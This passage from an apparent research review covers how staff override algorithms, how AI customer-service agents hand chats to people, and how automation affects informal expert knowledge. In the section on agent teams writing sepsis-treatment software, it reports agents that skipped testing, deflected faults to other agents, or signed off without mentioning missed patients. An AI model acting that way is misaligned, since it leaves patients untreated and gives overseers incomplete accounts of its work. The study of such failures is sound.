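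Hiring managers also have information that a test lacks, since they read applications and interview people. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that recruited for simple service jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could hire whomever they liked. Workers hired with the test stayed about 25% longer than those hired without it, after allowing for differences between places and periods. Longer stays mattered to the firms because the typical worker left after 99 days, several weeks of which were paid training.

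For each person hired, the researchers counted one exception for every better-rated applicant who went without a job. They divided the total by the most exceptions the manager could have made. If five green and five yellow applicants compete for two jobs and the manager hires one of each, the yellow recruit was hired ahead of four greens, which makes four exceptions. Hiring two yellows would have made ten, so the exception rate is 40%. The average exception rate was 22%.

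A high exception rate could mean that a manager is well informed or that the manager has favourites. Hoffman and colleagues separate the two with a model in which managers weigh both how good a worker will be and things the firm doesn't care about, such as shared interests or a mistaken hunch. Good information and bias both lead to more exceptions, but information leads to better recruits and bias to worse ones. Telling them apart therefore requires data on the quality of the recruits, not just the number of exceptions.

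Among 445 managers, those with an exception rate about ten percentage points higher hired people who stayed 6% to 7% less time, or about a week less for a typical stay. In the six firms that recorded output per hour, managers who made more exceptions did not hire more productive workers either.

Some applicants whom managers had passed over were hired in a later month. The green applicants in this group stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and the yellow applicants stayed about 12% longer. The greens also stayed about 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, but that difference could be due to chance.

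Nobody randomly assigned managers more or less freedom, and the data do not include job offers, so some apparent exceptions may have been cases where every green applicant turned the job down. That is less likely because the pattern held even when there were plenty of green applicants. The results are also averages. If a manager made three exceptions for good reasons and seven for bad ones, the recruits would be worse overall even though the manager had useful private information. Hoffman and colleagues therefore conclude that bias or error plays a part, but do not rule out private information.

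### Merchants and packers

In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) ran an experiment at a car parts retailer. They found that merchants who could override a data-driven tool reduced its profitability by 5.77% on average. The merchants did better than the tool on products whose sales were still growing, but worse on mature and declining ones. A likely reason is that merchants may know which cars are about to need a part, which helps most when the product is new and the tool has little sales history to learn from.

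Alibaba's warehouse software tells packers which box to use and what order to pack the items in. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, found that packers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages. Imdahl, summarising the study in a talk, said they chose a bigger box in about three-quarters of these cases. Packing took longer when packers departed from the instructions, though awkward packages probably take longer anyway.

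Sun and colleagues distinguish two ways that packers depart from an algorithm's instructions. In an "information deviation", the packer knows more than the algorithm and finds a better solution. In a "complexity deviation", the packer dislikes the instruction, can't carry it out exactly, or chooses not to. They built a new algorithm that predicted when packers would switch to a bigger box and changed the instructions in advance. In a randomised trial, packers switched boxes for 23.8% of the packages that the new algorithm targeted, down from 29.5%, and packing time for those packages fell by 4.5%.

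The trial suggests that packers' departures from instructions had some merit, since Alibaba saved time by moving the instructions towards what packers were already doing. The original algorithm was designed to fill boxes tightly, without accounting for how hard a tight box is to pack. A departure can therefore slow the work down and still be useful evidence of what is wrong with the software. The trial did not test whether packers should be free to depart from instructions.

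### What separates helpful departures from harmful ones

| Who departed | What they could know that the software did not | Other likely reasons to depart | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline staff | What the caller said, and the family's correct history | Fear of missing an abused child | Caught many scores that were too low, few that were too high |
| Hiring managers | Impressions from an interview | Liking a candidate, or overconfidence | Recruits left sooner |
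| Merchants, growing products | Demand that sales data did not yet show | Enthusiasm for a new product | Higher profit |
| Merchants, mature products | Probably little | Habit | Lower profit |
| Packers | How the items fit together in practice | A bigger box is easier | Slower packing, but a clue to a better algorithm |

Extra information is not enough to make an override right. Hiring managers had information from interviews that the test lacked, but those who relied most on their own judgement still did worse. Their impressions of an applicant may have little to do with whether that person will stay in a call centre for six months. The hotline staff, by contrast, had facts that bore directly on the decision, such as an earlier investigation that the tool had recorded as zero.

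Whether people improve on a system's decisions also depends on how weak the software is. The merchants are the most useful comparison, because they used the same tool throughout and beat it only where it probably had little data. The hotline staff also did well when the tool had lost part of the record. A well-built test based on data from thousands of past employees leaves much less room for improvement.

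Feedback and experience probably matter too, though the evidence is weaker. The hiring managers did not generally supervise the people they hired, so they may never have learned which of their hunches were wrong. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that managers' judgement may be more useful in skilled jobs with complicated tasks. The hotline staff had experience deciding without a score, but the study does not show how often they learned what happened to a family.

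A company may be able to allow some overrides and block others. At Zalando, an online fashion retailer where algorithms set most prices and managers can change them, Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues ran two field experiments covering about 700,000 products. Some of the managers' changes helped the business and others harmed it, and the researchers could partly predict which would help. This supports the merchants' result, which also suggests that good overrides tend to occur in recognisable kinds of case.

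None of these studies changed the conditions one at a time, so the list offers only plausible explanations. The outcomes also differ. The emergency doctors look poor if every error counts equally, but very good if a missed patient counts much more than a wasted bed. Before deciding that staff should override a system less often, a supervisor would need to know whether the staff were pursuing the goal the system was designed for.

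### Applying the test to language models

None of these studies tested a language model, and a language model could use much of the information that gave people their advantage. It could read a transcript of the hotline call, look up a patient's medicines, or detect that a family's history had suddenly become blank. Results from a nine-item score are therefore a poor guide to how much a doctor would add to a current model with access to the whole medical record.

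The paired test also becomes harder to use. Many patients share the same nine banded values, but hardly any two people describe a problem in the same words, so exact pairs would almost disappear. Alur and colleagues (2023) acknowledge that their method does not easily extend to such detailed inputs, and suggest letting X be the system's own prediction instead. A company could pair tickets that a language model had ranked as equally urgent, and check whether the ones that staff moved up turned out to be more serious. This would show whether staff add anything to that particular model, but not whether a better model could have worked out the same thing from the same ticket.

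### Cases that leave no override

Nearly all of this evidence comes from decisions that a system recorded. *Conform or Workaround?* is a partial exception because it draws on surveys of employees about how they used their company's main business software. It covers 228 employees in 57 groups at a Chinese company, and distinguishes workarounds inside the system, such as putting information in a field meant for something else, from those outside it, such as keeping a separate spreadsheet. Employees who used inside workarounds more performed better at their jobs, while those who relied more on outside ones performed worse. A further survey of 220 employees at a multinational company gave similar results.

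This is some evidence against assuming that people who leave the system know best. But it concerns employees' overall performance, so it can't establish whether any particular workaround was a good idea. Employees whose tasks the software handled badly might have both kept more spreadsheets and performed worse. The result also may not apply to workarounds very different from a spreadsheet, such as calling someone who knows the answer.

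When people bypass a system completely, there is usually nothing to analyse. Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don’t like an algorithm dictating their jobs* reports that managers have gone around a staffing algorithm that they say lacks context from the floor, but it is impossible to tell from complaints alone whether they were right. Recorded overrides may not be typical of complete bypasses. People may bypass a system when they are most confident that it is wrong, in which case override data understate what they know, or when they least want anyone to check their reasons.

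A bypass can even make the system look better than it is. Dana filled in the ticket form before she rang Tom, and the software gave her problem a low priority. Tom restored the key and the wages went out on time. Anyone who later compared priorities with outcomes would find a low-priority ticket with no override and no harm, and would count the ticket as correctly ranked.

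## Experiments with AI agents that hand cases to people

In the outcome studies, staff received a recommendation from software and could depart from it. An AI agent that talks to customers instead handles the case first, and a person takes over only if something triggers a handover. By then the agent may have given a wrong answer or annoyed the customer, and the person has to deal with that as well as the original problem.

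### How Alibaba's agent passed chats to staff

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment with 647 customer service workers on Taobao, Alibaba's main online marketplace, covering 680,676 chats in August 2024. Alibaba randomly assigned 302 workers to supervise an AI agent and 345 to continue without one. Nobody had the agent for the first two weeks, and the 302 workers used it from 15 to 31 August.

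The agent used a language model to identify the customer's problem, ask questions and propose a solution from Alibaba's standard procedures. It wrote to customers itself, unlike AI assistants that suggest replies to support staff. Alibaba allowed it to handle only standardised problems, which made up 5.8% of chats. Treated workers could watch these "AI-eligible" chats on a special screen while handling their other chats themselves. A worker typically had about three chats open at once.

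Two algorithms monitored the agent's chats. One tracked the customer's requests and triggered a "technical" escalation if they went beyond what the agent could do. The other checked for frustration or doubts about the service and triggered an "emotional" escalation. A supervisor could also take over without an alert. In each case, the worker then had to finish the chat. Customers could not start a handover directly, but an angry message might trigger one, so a customer who realized this would have the same reason to exaggerate as the patients who wrote "complex patient" on English triage forms.

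In one chat, a customer had paid 653 for a product and received a refund of 598. The AI agent replied that the refund had gone through and there was no problem. A worker took over, found a service fee that the customer had not included in the claim, and refunded it. The fee was probably in the order record, so missing it looks like a limit of the agent's reasoning.

### What changed when workers got the agent

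The experiment assigned the agent to workers at random, so the differences between the two groups are good evidence of its overall effect. Chats became 3.2% shorter on average. Customer ratings did not clearly change, and neither did the share of customers who came back about the same problem within seven days.

These averages combine two opposite effects on ratings. AI-eligible chats became 16.8% shorter, but their ratings fell by 0.412 points on a five-point scale. Repeat contacts about these chats rose by 2.3 percentage points, which could be chance. But when the researchers analysed the data by hour instead of by day, the rise was 2.5 percentage points and statistically significant, so the agent may have left a few more problems unsolved.

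Ratings for the chats that the agent did not handle rose by 0.091 points, and these chats became 1.8% shorter. Treated workers switched away from them slightly less often and spent about six seconds less per chat on something else. Pay may also have contributed, because Alibaba paid a quality bonus on these chats, whereas the paper describes pay for AI-eligible chats as depending only on volume. The gain per chat was small, but it applied to 94% of chats, which was enough to offset the larger loss on the rest.

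### Early and late handovers

The experiment did not randomly assign chats to different kinds of handover, so randomization alone cannot show which kinds worked. Wang and colleagues therefore took 11,069 chats that the agent had started and matched each to a similar chat that a control worker handled throughout. They matched on the type of problem, the tone and urgency of the customer's first message, the customer's history and the worker's past performance.

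| What happened | Share of the agent's chats | Duration | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical alert | 44.1% | +19.1% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Emotional alert | 8.6% | +40.8% | +6.0 points | −0.928 |
| Supervisor stepped in unprompted | 12.3% | +9.5% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.524 |
| No handover | 35.0% | −64.6% | No clear change | −0.858 |

The paper treats differences in the logarithm of duration as percentages, which is accurate only for small changes. With the correct conversion, the chats with an emotional alert were about 50% longer, and those with no handover were about 48% shorter.

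Workers brought quality back to the level of an ordinary human chat after a technical alert, though this took extra time, but not after an emotional alert. Customers also gave low ratings to chats that the agent finished alone, although they did not come back more often. Weighted by their number, these chats account for about two-thirds of the total fall in ratings, yet a company that relied on its deflection rate would count them all as successes. Wang and colleagues suggest that customers disliked the agent's way of communicating.

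The emotional result is less certain than it appears in the table. Matching made the chats similar at the start, but every customer in the emotional group later showed frustration or doubt, while the matched group includes many who would have stayed calm whoever served them. The fall of 0.928 points therefore includes the effect of more difficult customers or problems, as well as any harm from the agent and the late handover. A fairer comparison would use human-only chats in which the customer had become equally frustrated. The supervisors' unprompted handovers have a similar problem, since workers may have chosen chats they thought they could save.

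Emotional alerts tended to come late in a chat, after frustration had built up, while technical alerts and unprompted handovers came much earlier. The researchers conclude that early intervention is essential. This is plausible, but the experiment did not vary the timing of intervention. Alibaba could test it by handing over some randomly chosen chats at the first sign of irritation and others at the usual threshold.

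Workers also seemed to make less effort after late handovers. They sent an average of 8.9 messages after an emotional alert, compared with 10.0 after a technical one and 9.9 when they stepped in unprompted. As rated by a language model, they took the initiative in 44% of the chats with an emotional alert and about 57% of the others, but showed about as much empathy. Wang and colleagues think workers gave up on chats that seemed beyond repair. The drop of about one message is modest, and there may be less left to ask late in a chat, but that is harder to apply to the fall in initiative.

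An experiment in debt collection avoids part of the selection problem, because people took over from the AI on a set schedule. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that AI callers were much less effective than human callers at getting borrowers to repay. Replacing the AI with people six days after a missed payment closed much of the gap. But a year later, borrowers first called by the AI had repaid 1% less of the original late payment than those called only by people, and they were more likely to miss later payments. This supports the idea that a handover cannot always undo a poor start, although a borrower avoiding a debt is very different from a customer who wants a refund.

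Alibaba developed its agent in May 2024, and AI has improved greatly since then. A current model would probably solve many of the problems that triggered technical alerts, and it might detect irritation sooner. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how a current agent would perform. It would still be hard to choose when to call a person in chats that a better agent couldn't finish.

### A handover that patients expected

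Some AI agents are designed to hand cases to people. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested PreA, a chatbot that interviews patients before they see a hospital specialist and writes a referral report for the doctor. They randomly assigned patients at two hospitals in western China to use PreA alone, use it with help from staff, or not use it. The analysis covered 2,069 patients and 111 specialists.

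Patients spent about three and a half minutes with the chatbot, PreA, and specialists read its report in about 15 seconds. Consultations then averaged 3.1 minutes, compared with 4.4 without PreA. Specialists rated the report's value for coordinating care at 3.7 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the usual report. Patients also found it easier to communicate with the doctor. Help from staff made no measurable difference.

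The usual report contained only the patient's age and sex, so the trial shows that PreA's report was much better than one with almost no information, but not that it was as good as a referral from a family doctor. Patients spent more time in total when the interview is counted, and a shorter consultation is not in itself better care. But there was little sign that doctors simply copied the chatbot, since a classifier could not reliably distinguish their notes on PreA patients from those on other patients.

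PreA's reports agreed with the specialists' notes on the diagnosis in 66.7% of cases and disagreed in fewer than 6%. In the remaining cases, more than a quarter of the total, the specialist had written no diagnosis. A handover report can therefore be more complete than the expert's own notes.

PreA's task was probably easier than that of Alibaba's agent. Every patient was going to see a doctor, so the chatbot never had to decide who needed one, and patients had no reason to feel that it was keeping them from a person. The trial is good evidence about handing cases over, but it did not test whether the chatbot could decide which cases to hand over.

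### Testing handovers on synthetic customers

Banks have to decide when an automated chat should stop, because some people who report fraud are in distress. In *Helping Customers in Distress*, Atreya, Wagner and colleagues (2026) describe an agent they developed at NatWest, a British bank. It asks customers about a suspicious payment and classifies the case as fraud, a scam, a dispute or inconclusive. A second agent looks for reasons to end the chat, such as signs that the customer is vulnerable. If it finds one, it directs the customer to a better option, such as a specialist team's phone line.

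The researchers tested the classifier on about 3,000 cases using synthetic customers, language models instructed to behave like particular callers. They based each customer on the transcript of a real phone call and details of the transaction. They tested the handovers with a set of trigger phrases. Precision (the share of handovers that were warranted) and recall (the share of warranted handovers that the agent made) were both above 90%.

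Synthetic tests let researchers repeat a rare situation hundreds of times, remove one fact to see whether the agent asks for it, and make mistakes without hurting anyone. Researchers also know the right answer in advance. A high score is good evidence that an agent responds to the signals in the test.

A test based on messages that reveal vulnerability is much weaker evidence about vulnerable people who don't reveal it. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 customers are vulnerable, but only 30 of them write anything that shows it. An agent that detects 90% of such messages will find 27 of the 50, a recall of 54%, but its recall on the test would still be 90%.

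Transcripts also leave out tone of voice and the people who hung up, went to a branch or never reported the fraud. They include facts that staff drew out with patient questioning, which a synthetic customer may volunteer too easily. NatWest's agent blocks messages that are not in English, so a frightened customer writing in another language might be blocked before a trigger phrase could help.

A study of medical advice shows how far simulated users can differ from real ones. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what to do. Some used one of three language models, and the rest used whatever they normally would at home. The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when given the full scenario directly, but people using them did so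 in fewer than 34.5%.

This was partly because people left out information. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information, and the person added more symptoms later in only seven of those. One person seems to have deliberately held back a fact to check the model's answer. These participants had received a full written description of the case, whereas a real patient or fraud victim may not know which details matter.

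The researchers then replaced the people with simulated patients, who named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases. The simulated patients' results on a scenario did not predict real people's results on it. The models date from 2024, and a current one may be better at asking for missing details. NatWest's synthetic customers may also be more realistic, because they draw on real calls. But when the bank's experts played the customer, the agent's accuracy was 16% above that of the old phone menu, compared with gains of 20% to 31% with synthetic customers. This gap is some reason for caution, but it does not prove that the synthetic customers were easier, because the two tests may have used different cases.

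Atreya and colleagues also used a language model to judge the agent's conversations. The model agreed with human experts in at least 79% of ratings for qualities such as factual accuracy, but in only about 60% for empathy and for whether a conversation might frustrate the customer. These were yes-or-no ratings, so two judges guessing at random would agree about half the time. Frustration that a customer has already expressed is easier to detect. At Alibaba, a language model and human raters agreed on 87% of ratings of how negative customers' messages were, but an agent that waits for such messages is likely to hand the case over late.

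### Problems that agents did not pass on

Deferral also depends on how an agent weighs the risk of being wrong. In *Act or Escalate?* (2026), acting on a wrong answer costs *c*<sub>w</sub>, and asking a person costs *c*<sub>l</sub> in labour. An agent with probability *p* of being wrong should escalate when *p* × *c*<sub>w</sub> is greater than *c*<sub>l</sub>. If an error costs $100 and a review costs $5, the agent should escalate whenever its chance of error exceeds 5%. Language models differ widely in when they escalate, but the study found that training one on worked examples of reasoning brought it close to the best policy, including in subjects it had not trained on.

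The rule works only if the agent's estimate of *p* is about right. An agent that received only Dana's payroll ticket, without the bank's deadline, might estimate its chance of error at 2% and act, even if it had learned the rule well.

Sharing a job among several agents can also leave a problem that none of them handles. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same programming tasks to a single agent and to a team in which a manager agent divided the work among eight others. One task was to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked for at least 95% of sepsis cases to be treated, at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. The agents could not meet both goals, so they had to decide which to sacrifice. Reaching 95% meant treating 27 of the 28 sepsis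 cases among the 100 test patients, which would cost at least $1,445 per patient.

The teams' software usually missed more sepsis cases than the single agent's. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models in the study, the share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team. Two other models had gaps of about 35 points, and the remaining two had gaps of five points or less. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. A supervisor could not have predicted a team's behaviour from tests of one agent, or from the same team's results on another task.

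The researchers used a language model to look for explanations in the transcripts. On the sepsis task, agents in teams were less likely to run the finished software on real data, to discover that it missed patients, and to try to fix it. Some said another agent should deal with the fault, some argued that it didn't need fixing, and others signed off without mentioning it. Adjusting for testing, discovery and attempted fixes shrank the average gap on this task from 24 points to about four.

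On the news task, the same behaviours explained only 16% of the gap, a share that was not statistically significant. Srinivasan and colleagues also note that they observed these behaviours without controlling them, so the analysis cannot prove that the behaviours caused the gap. The model that labelled the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, which might have influenced its labels, although it had to support each one with a quotation.

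One version of the team required any agent with a safety concern to take it to the manager. This did not reliably close the gap, probably because the agents seldom had anything to report. In the ordinary teams, an agent discovered harm in only about 27% of sepsis runs. Making one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, and giving every agent a written safety specification, worked most consistently.

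These teams included no people, and the researchers deliberately set conflicting goals, so a team that saved money was following part of its instructions. The results are still relevant to any company that splits intake, classification and replies among several agents, because each agent could do its part as instructed without any of them checking whether the customer got help.

### When a person checks an AI "employee"

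A person who receives an AI system's work may also check it less carefully than the company expects. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) worked with the research institute of Boston Consulting Group (BCG) to test this. They gave 813 human resources and finance managers 20 minutes to review up to five documents containing deliberate errors. Some managers read that they had used an AI tool to write the drafts. Others read that the author was ALEX-3, an "AI employee" they supervised, and others that it was Alex, a human employee they supervised. The documents were the same in each case.

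Across all the managers, the label had no statistically significant effect on any of the main outcomes. But among managers whose organisations already listed AI agents on their organisational or workflow charts, calling the author an AI employee instead of an AI tool lowered the accuracy score by about 16%. The score combines the share of errors that a manager found with the share of flagged items that were errors, and both fell. With the employee label, these managers also assigned nine percentage points less of the responsibility to themselves and eight points more to the AI.

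This subgroup is small. In the initial survey of 1,261 managers, 23% worked in such organisations. If the share was similar among those who finished the experiment, the subgroup had about 190 managers, or roughly 60 for each label. They also tended to work for larger firms and in technology or finance. The researchers checked whether company size, industry or the managers' own use of AI could explain the pattern, but none reproduced it. The result is plausible but needs repeating with more people from these organisations.

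Public accounts have often made this finding sound more general. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) reports that managers found 18% fewer errors, without mentioning the subgroup. Rogelberg (2026), in *Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*, also omits the subgroup. Krass, in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, mentions it and quotes a manager whose organisation had named its agent Kevin. People there would ask, "Why did Kevin make a mistake?" when something went wrong.

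Managers in the subgroup were also 22 percentage points more likely to request another review when the author was an AI employee, from a base of 50%. One of the researchers described this to Rogelberg as "passing the buck". Some of the requests may have been sensible, however, because they came from managers who knew they had checked badly. The experiment paid managers who requested a review if they had found fewer than half of the errors, and penalised them if they had found most.

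Cost affected how often managers requested another review far more than the label did. Among managers who believed that an AI tool had written the drafts, 98% requested another review when it was free, but only 45% did so when an unnecessary request would cost them money. The number of second opinions that a company's staff request may therefore depend more on what asking costs them than on how many cases need one.

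## Evidence on lost informal help and tacit knowledge

An organisation that makes people use software instead of ringing someone they know could lose three things. It could lose people's access to a helper, if Dana can no longer reach Tom. It could lose the knowledge itself, if Tom leaves and nobody else knows that updates wipe the signing key. And it could lose chances for others to learn, if junior engineers no longer overhear Tom's calls. The evidence for these losses varies a lot.

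| Possible loss | Grade |
|---|---|
| The route to a person who can help | Shown for one state that replaced local caseworkers with call centres, though other changes contributed. Plausible for unofficial contacts like Tom. |
| The knowledge that person held | Unsupported as a general claim, because an AI assistant has spread good workers' methods. Plausible for knowledge that never enters the records. |
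| The occasions on which others learned it | Plausible, mostly from workers' own accounts. |

### When Indiana replaced its caseworkers

In December 2006, Indiana gave IBM a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract to modernise its welfare system. Until then, each local caseworker had looked after a set group of families, met them in person and guided them through the forms. About 1,500 of the welfare agency's 2,200 employees moved to IBM's call centres, and people now applied online or by phone. Software put each task into a queue, and callers spoke to a different operator every time.

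In *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs*, Wu and Meyer (2023) used records on nearly 3 million recipients to estimate how this affected enrolment in three programmes: SNAP, which helps people on low incomes buy food; TANF, which pays cash to poor families with children; and Medicaid, which covers medical costs.

The state introduced the system in 12 counties in October 2007, 27 more in March 2008 and another 20 that May. It then stopped the rollout because the system was working badly, so 33 of the 92 counties never changed over. Wu and Meyer compared the 59 automated counties with 31 of the other 33, leaving out the two most populous because they were too unlike the rest.

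The study used difference-in-differences, which compares how much enrolment changed in each group. A simple before-and-after count would mislead, because a recession was pushing more people onto benefits. Suppose two counties each start with 1,000 people on SNAP, and a year later the automated county has 1,020 and the other has 1,200. Enrolment rose in both, but the automated county has 15% fewer recipients than if it had kept pace.

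The method assumes that the two groups would have followed the same trend without IBM. Nobody can check this directly, but their SNAP enrolment had moved in parallel for 18 years. The staggered start also helps, because a statewide event would have affected every county at once, but enrolment in each wave of counties tracked enrolment in the unautomated counties until that wave's start date. However, the waves were only seven months apart, so most of the estimate comes from comparing automated counties with those that were never automated.

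After a year, enrolment in the automated counties was 15% lower for SNAP, 24% lower for TANF and 4% lower for Medicaid. The Medicaid estimate is the least certain, because it is no longer statistically significant when the analysis allows for neighbouring counties having similar outcomes. The Medicaid decline was also the most persistent, with enrolment still 2% lower four years after the state abandoned the system.

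Among people who had been receiving all three programmes, TANF enrolment fell by an average of 11.5% over the next three years and SNAP enrolment by 4.2%, while Medicaid enrolment hardly changed, so the programmes did not differ simply because they served different people. The system reduced enrolment most where people had to deal with it most often. TANF recipients had to renew every six months and report every change in income, whereas Medicaid recipients typically renewed once a year.

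Some of the fall may have been desirable. The state wanted to reduce fraud, and overpayments of SNAP fell sharply after 2008. New SNAP recipients in the automated counties were also poorer than those elsewhere, which suggests that the system put off some people who needed help less. But people who left SNAP in the automated counties had incomes 7.9% lower and a disability rate 5.1% higher than people who left it in other counties. An anti-fraud measure that mainly removed people who didn't qualify would probably not have had this result.

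### How much of the fall was due to losing a caseworker

Wu and Meyer's estimates measure the combined effect of all the changes in the automated counties, including the loss of a familiar caseworker. Tens of thousands of calls went unanswered, and many operators had too little training. Staff often treated a mistake on a form as a refusal to cooperate, and their letters did not explain the mistake. IBM also made people resubmit documents that the state held only on paper. The backlog of unprocessed documents grew from about 11,000 in December 2007 to nearly 283,000 by early 2009. Call-centre workers sometimes recommended refusing an application early to make their processing times look better.

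The recession is a less likely explanation. Unemployment followed similar trends in both groups of counties, and the SNAP results changed little when Wu and Meyer added counties across the state border to the comparison.

The timing of the recovery in SNAP enrolment suggests that backlogs and errors caused some of the decline. Enrolment began to recover around the time the state revised IBM's contract, before it moved eligibility decisions back to local offices. If the loss of caseworkers had caused the whole decline, enrolment should have stayed low until that move.

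One result points more directly to lost informal help. As a check, Wu and Meyer looked at programmes that IBM did not run. Enrolment barely changed in Social Security or Medicare, but it fell by 2% to 3% in Supplemental Security Income (SSI), which supports poor people who are elderly or disabled. They suggest that caseworkers had been telling people about SSI. A caseworker helping someone renew SNAP might notice a disability and mention SSI, while an operator handling separate tasks from a queue has less reason to. The fall could also mean that the two groups of counties were diverging for some other reason, which would cast a little doubt on the main estimates as well.

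Indiana's caseworkers were an official source of help, while Tom is an unofficial one. Dana could probably find Tom again through a colleague, but a family in Indiana had no other way to get food aid. The study therefore shows that a change of this kind can cut people off from help, but it cannot show how much a company loses when its staff stop phoning one another.

Reaching a person also doesn't help if that person can't do anything. One woman in Indiana missed an interview because she was in hospital with terminal cancer. According to the state's later lawsuit against IBM, she called to explain and lost her benefits anyway.

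Bank staff describe a milder version of the same problem. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers about the AI systems they used, including five at banks where software approves or refuses loans. A loan officer recalled two friends in very similar situations, only one of whom got a loan. All he could tell the other was "Uh, I don't know man, I'm sorry." Two branch managers described customers who had gone bankrupt because of a natural disaster or a medical insurance problem, and said they had little opportunity to record such circumstances in the software. These customers could still talk to a person, but that person no longer had the information or authority to help.

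### An assistant that spread good workers' methods

The strongest evidence that the knowledge of experienced staff need not disappear when software takes over part of their work comes from *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023; final journal version 2025). The study covered 5,172 customer support agents at a large American company that sells software to small businesses. Most of the agents worked in the Philippines, and a typical customer chat took about 40 minutes.

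Mainly between autumn 2020 and early 2021, the company gave some of these agents an AI assistant built on an early GPT language model. Its developers had trained it on past support chats, labelled with each chat's outcome and whether the company rated the agent a top performer. The assistant suggested replies and linked to technical documents. Agents could edit or ignore its suggestions, and they followed 38% of them on average.

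Agents with the assistant solved about 15% more problems per hour, up from an average of just under two. Chats became about 9% shorter, and agents handled more of them at once. Neither the share of problems they solved nor customer satisfaction clearly changed. The least skilled fifth of agents solved 36% more problems per hour, while the most skilled fifth did not improve. Agents with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience and no assistant.

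Managers decided which agents got the assistant first and might have picked those who were about to improve anyway. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore compared each agent's change with that of agents who did not yet have it. The company had also run a small pilot with randomly chosen agents. It no longer has records of who was in the control group, but the 22 agents who received the assistant improved relative to other agents by about as much as in the main comparison.

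Several findings suggest that the assistant passed on good agents' methods instead of merely helping people type faster. Less skilled agents changed their wording most, and they came to write more like skilled agents. Time savings were largest on moderately unusual problems, at 14%, compared with about 10% on the most common ones. A new agent probably knows how to reset a password but may never have seen a wage deduction for child support.

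Customers also became more polite and were less likely to ask for a manager, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues interpret as greater confidence in the agents. Fewer such requests, like a higher deflection rate, can also mean that people are giving up. That seems unlikely here, because agents solved at least as large a share of problems as before. Still, in a few cases a fluent reply may have discouraged a customer who needed somebody with more authority.

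*Generative AI in Action* (2026) supports part of this picture with newer evidence from a field experiment at Alibaba. The assistant in this experiment helped support staff diagnose a problem and propose a solution, whereas the agent that Wang and colleagues studied wrote to customers itself. Staff worked faster both early in the chat, when they had the assistant, and later, when they did not.

Much of what the American assistant passed on was probably what Collins calls relational knowledge, which people could state but usually share by working together. The model learned from skilled agents' conversations that were already on record, so no agent had to write a manual. But Tom gives his advice by phone, and a model trained on the company's tickets would learn only that Dana reported a fault and that it went away. The American assistant was also designed to offer no suggestion when it had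 too little training data, as would often happen with a fault that only one company has ever had.

A company can fix part of this by recording more, for example by transcribing Tom's calls. The knowledge most at risk from automation is what experts use where the company keeps no record, so the claim that automation destroys what experts know is too broad.

### Whether the knowledge stays current

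Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that if experts begin to copy an assistant that learns from them, later versions could have fewer original answers to learn from. The most skilled agents at the American company followed the assistant's suggestions more often over time, although their share of solved problems and their customer ratings fell slightly. The study found no sign that later versions had become less useful. Agents who joined later, and so started with a more recent version, gained about as much in their first month as those who had joined earlier. But this comparison covers only a few months, too short a period to rule out a slow decline.

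Experts might also hold back what they know. *Expertise capture in workplace AI* (Ekelhart, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) uses "expertise capture" to mean the transfer of workers' knowledge and judgment into AI systems that their employer controls. In one example, a support worker rejects an AI system's reply and grants a customer an approved exception for financial hardship. The software logs the correction, a quality team turns it into a model answer, and the system retrieves that answer in later cases. The company may then use it to train the next assistant. If the worker leaves, they lose access to this resource, while the company keeps it.

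Ekelhart and colleagues argue that workers who expect an employer to use their contributions against them start to withhold knowledge, and they cite research linking insecurity about AI to such withholding. The argument is plausible and fits the maintenance workers in Crozier's factory, whose power came from knowing how to repair the machines. But Ekelhart and colleagues present no new data, so they do not show how much workers withhold or whether the AI systems get worse as a result.

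Workers may also find it hard to withhold their methods when the assistant records their work by default. Ekelhart and colleagues note that a worker might have to stop using the tool altogether, which is a disadvantage if everyone else is faster with it. They mention a programme at Meta that records employees' screens and keystrokes to train AI agents. This would capture some methods that nobody chose to share.

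Old knowledge can also do harm if nobody removes it. Suppose the supplier of Dana's payroll program fixes the update so that it no longer wipes the key. If Tom's outdated advice is a note in a searchable store, somebody can delete it. Removing it is much harder if the company has used it to train a model. Ekelhart and colleagues note that the available methods are hard to verify and can damage the model's other abilities. They also describe how the link to the original contributor weakens as software summarises and combines material. People who don't know that the advice came from Tom won't know to ask him whether it is still true.

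But a current AI agent would not depend entirely on Tom. It could read the supplier's notes on the new update, or try the program on a test machine and find that the key was still there. This should keep its technical knowledge fairly up to date. These methods would work less well for things that are neither published nor testable, such as which person at the bank will accept a file half an hour late.

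### Fewer chances to learn from colleagues

People also learn by being nearby when a colleague solves a problem, as Orr's photocopier technicians did when they told stories over meals. If software assigns the work and answers the questions, people may have fewer chances to learn this way.

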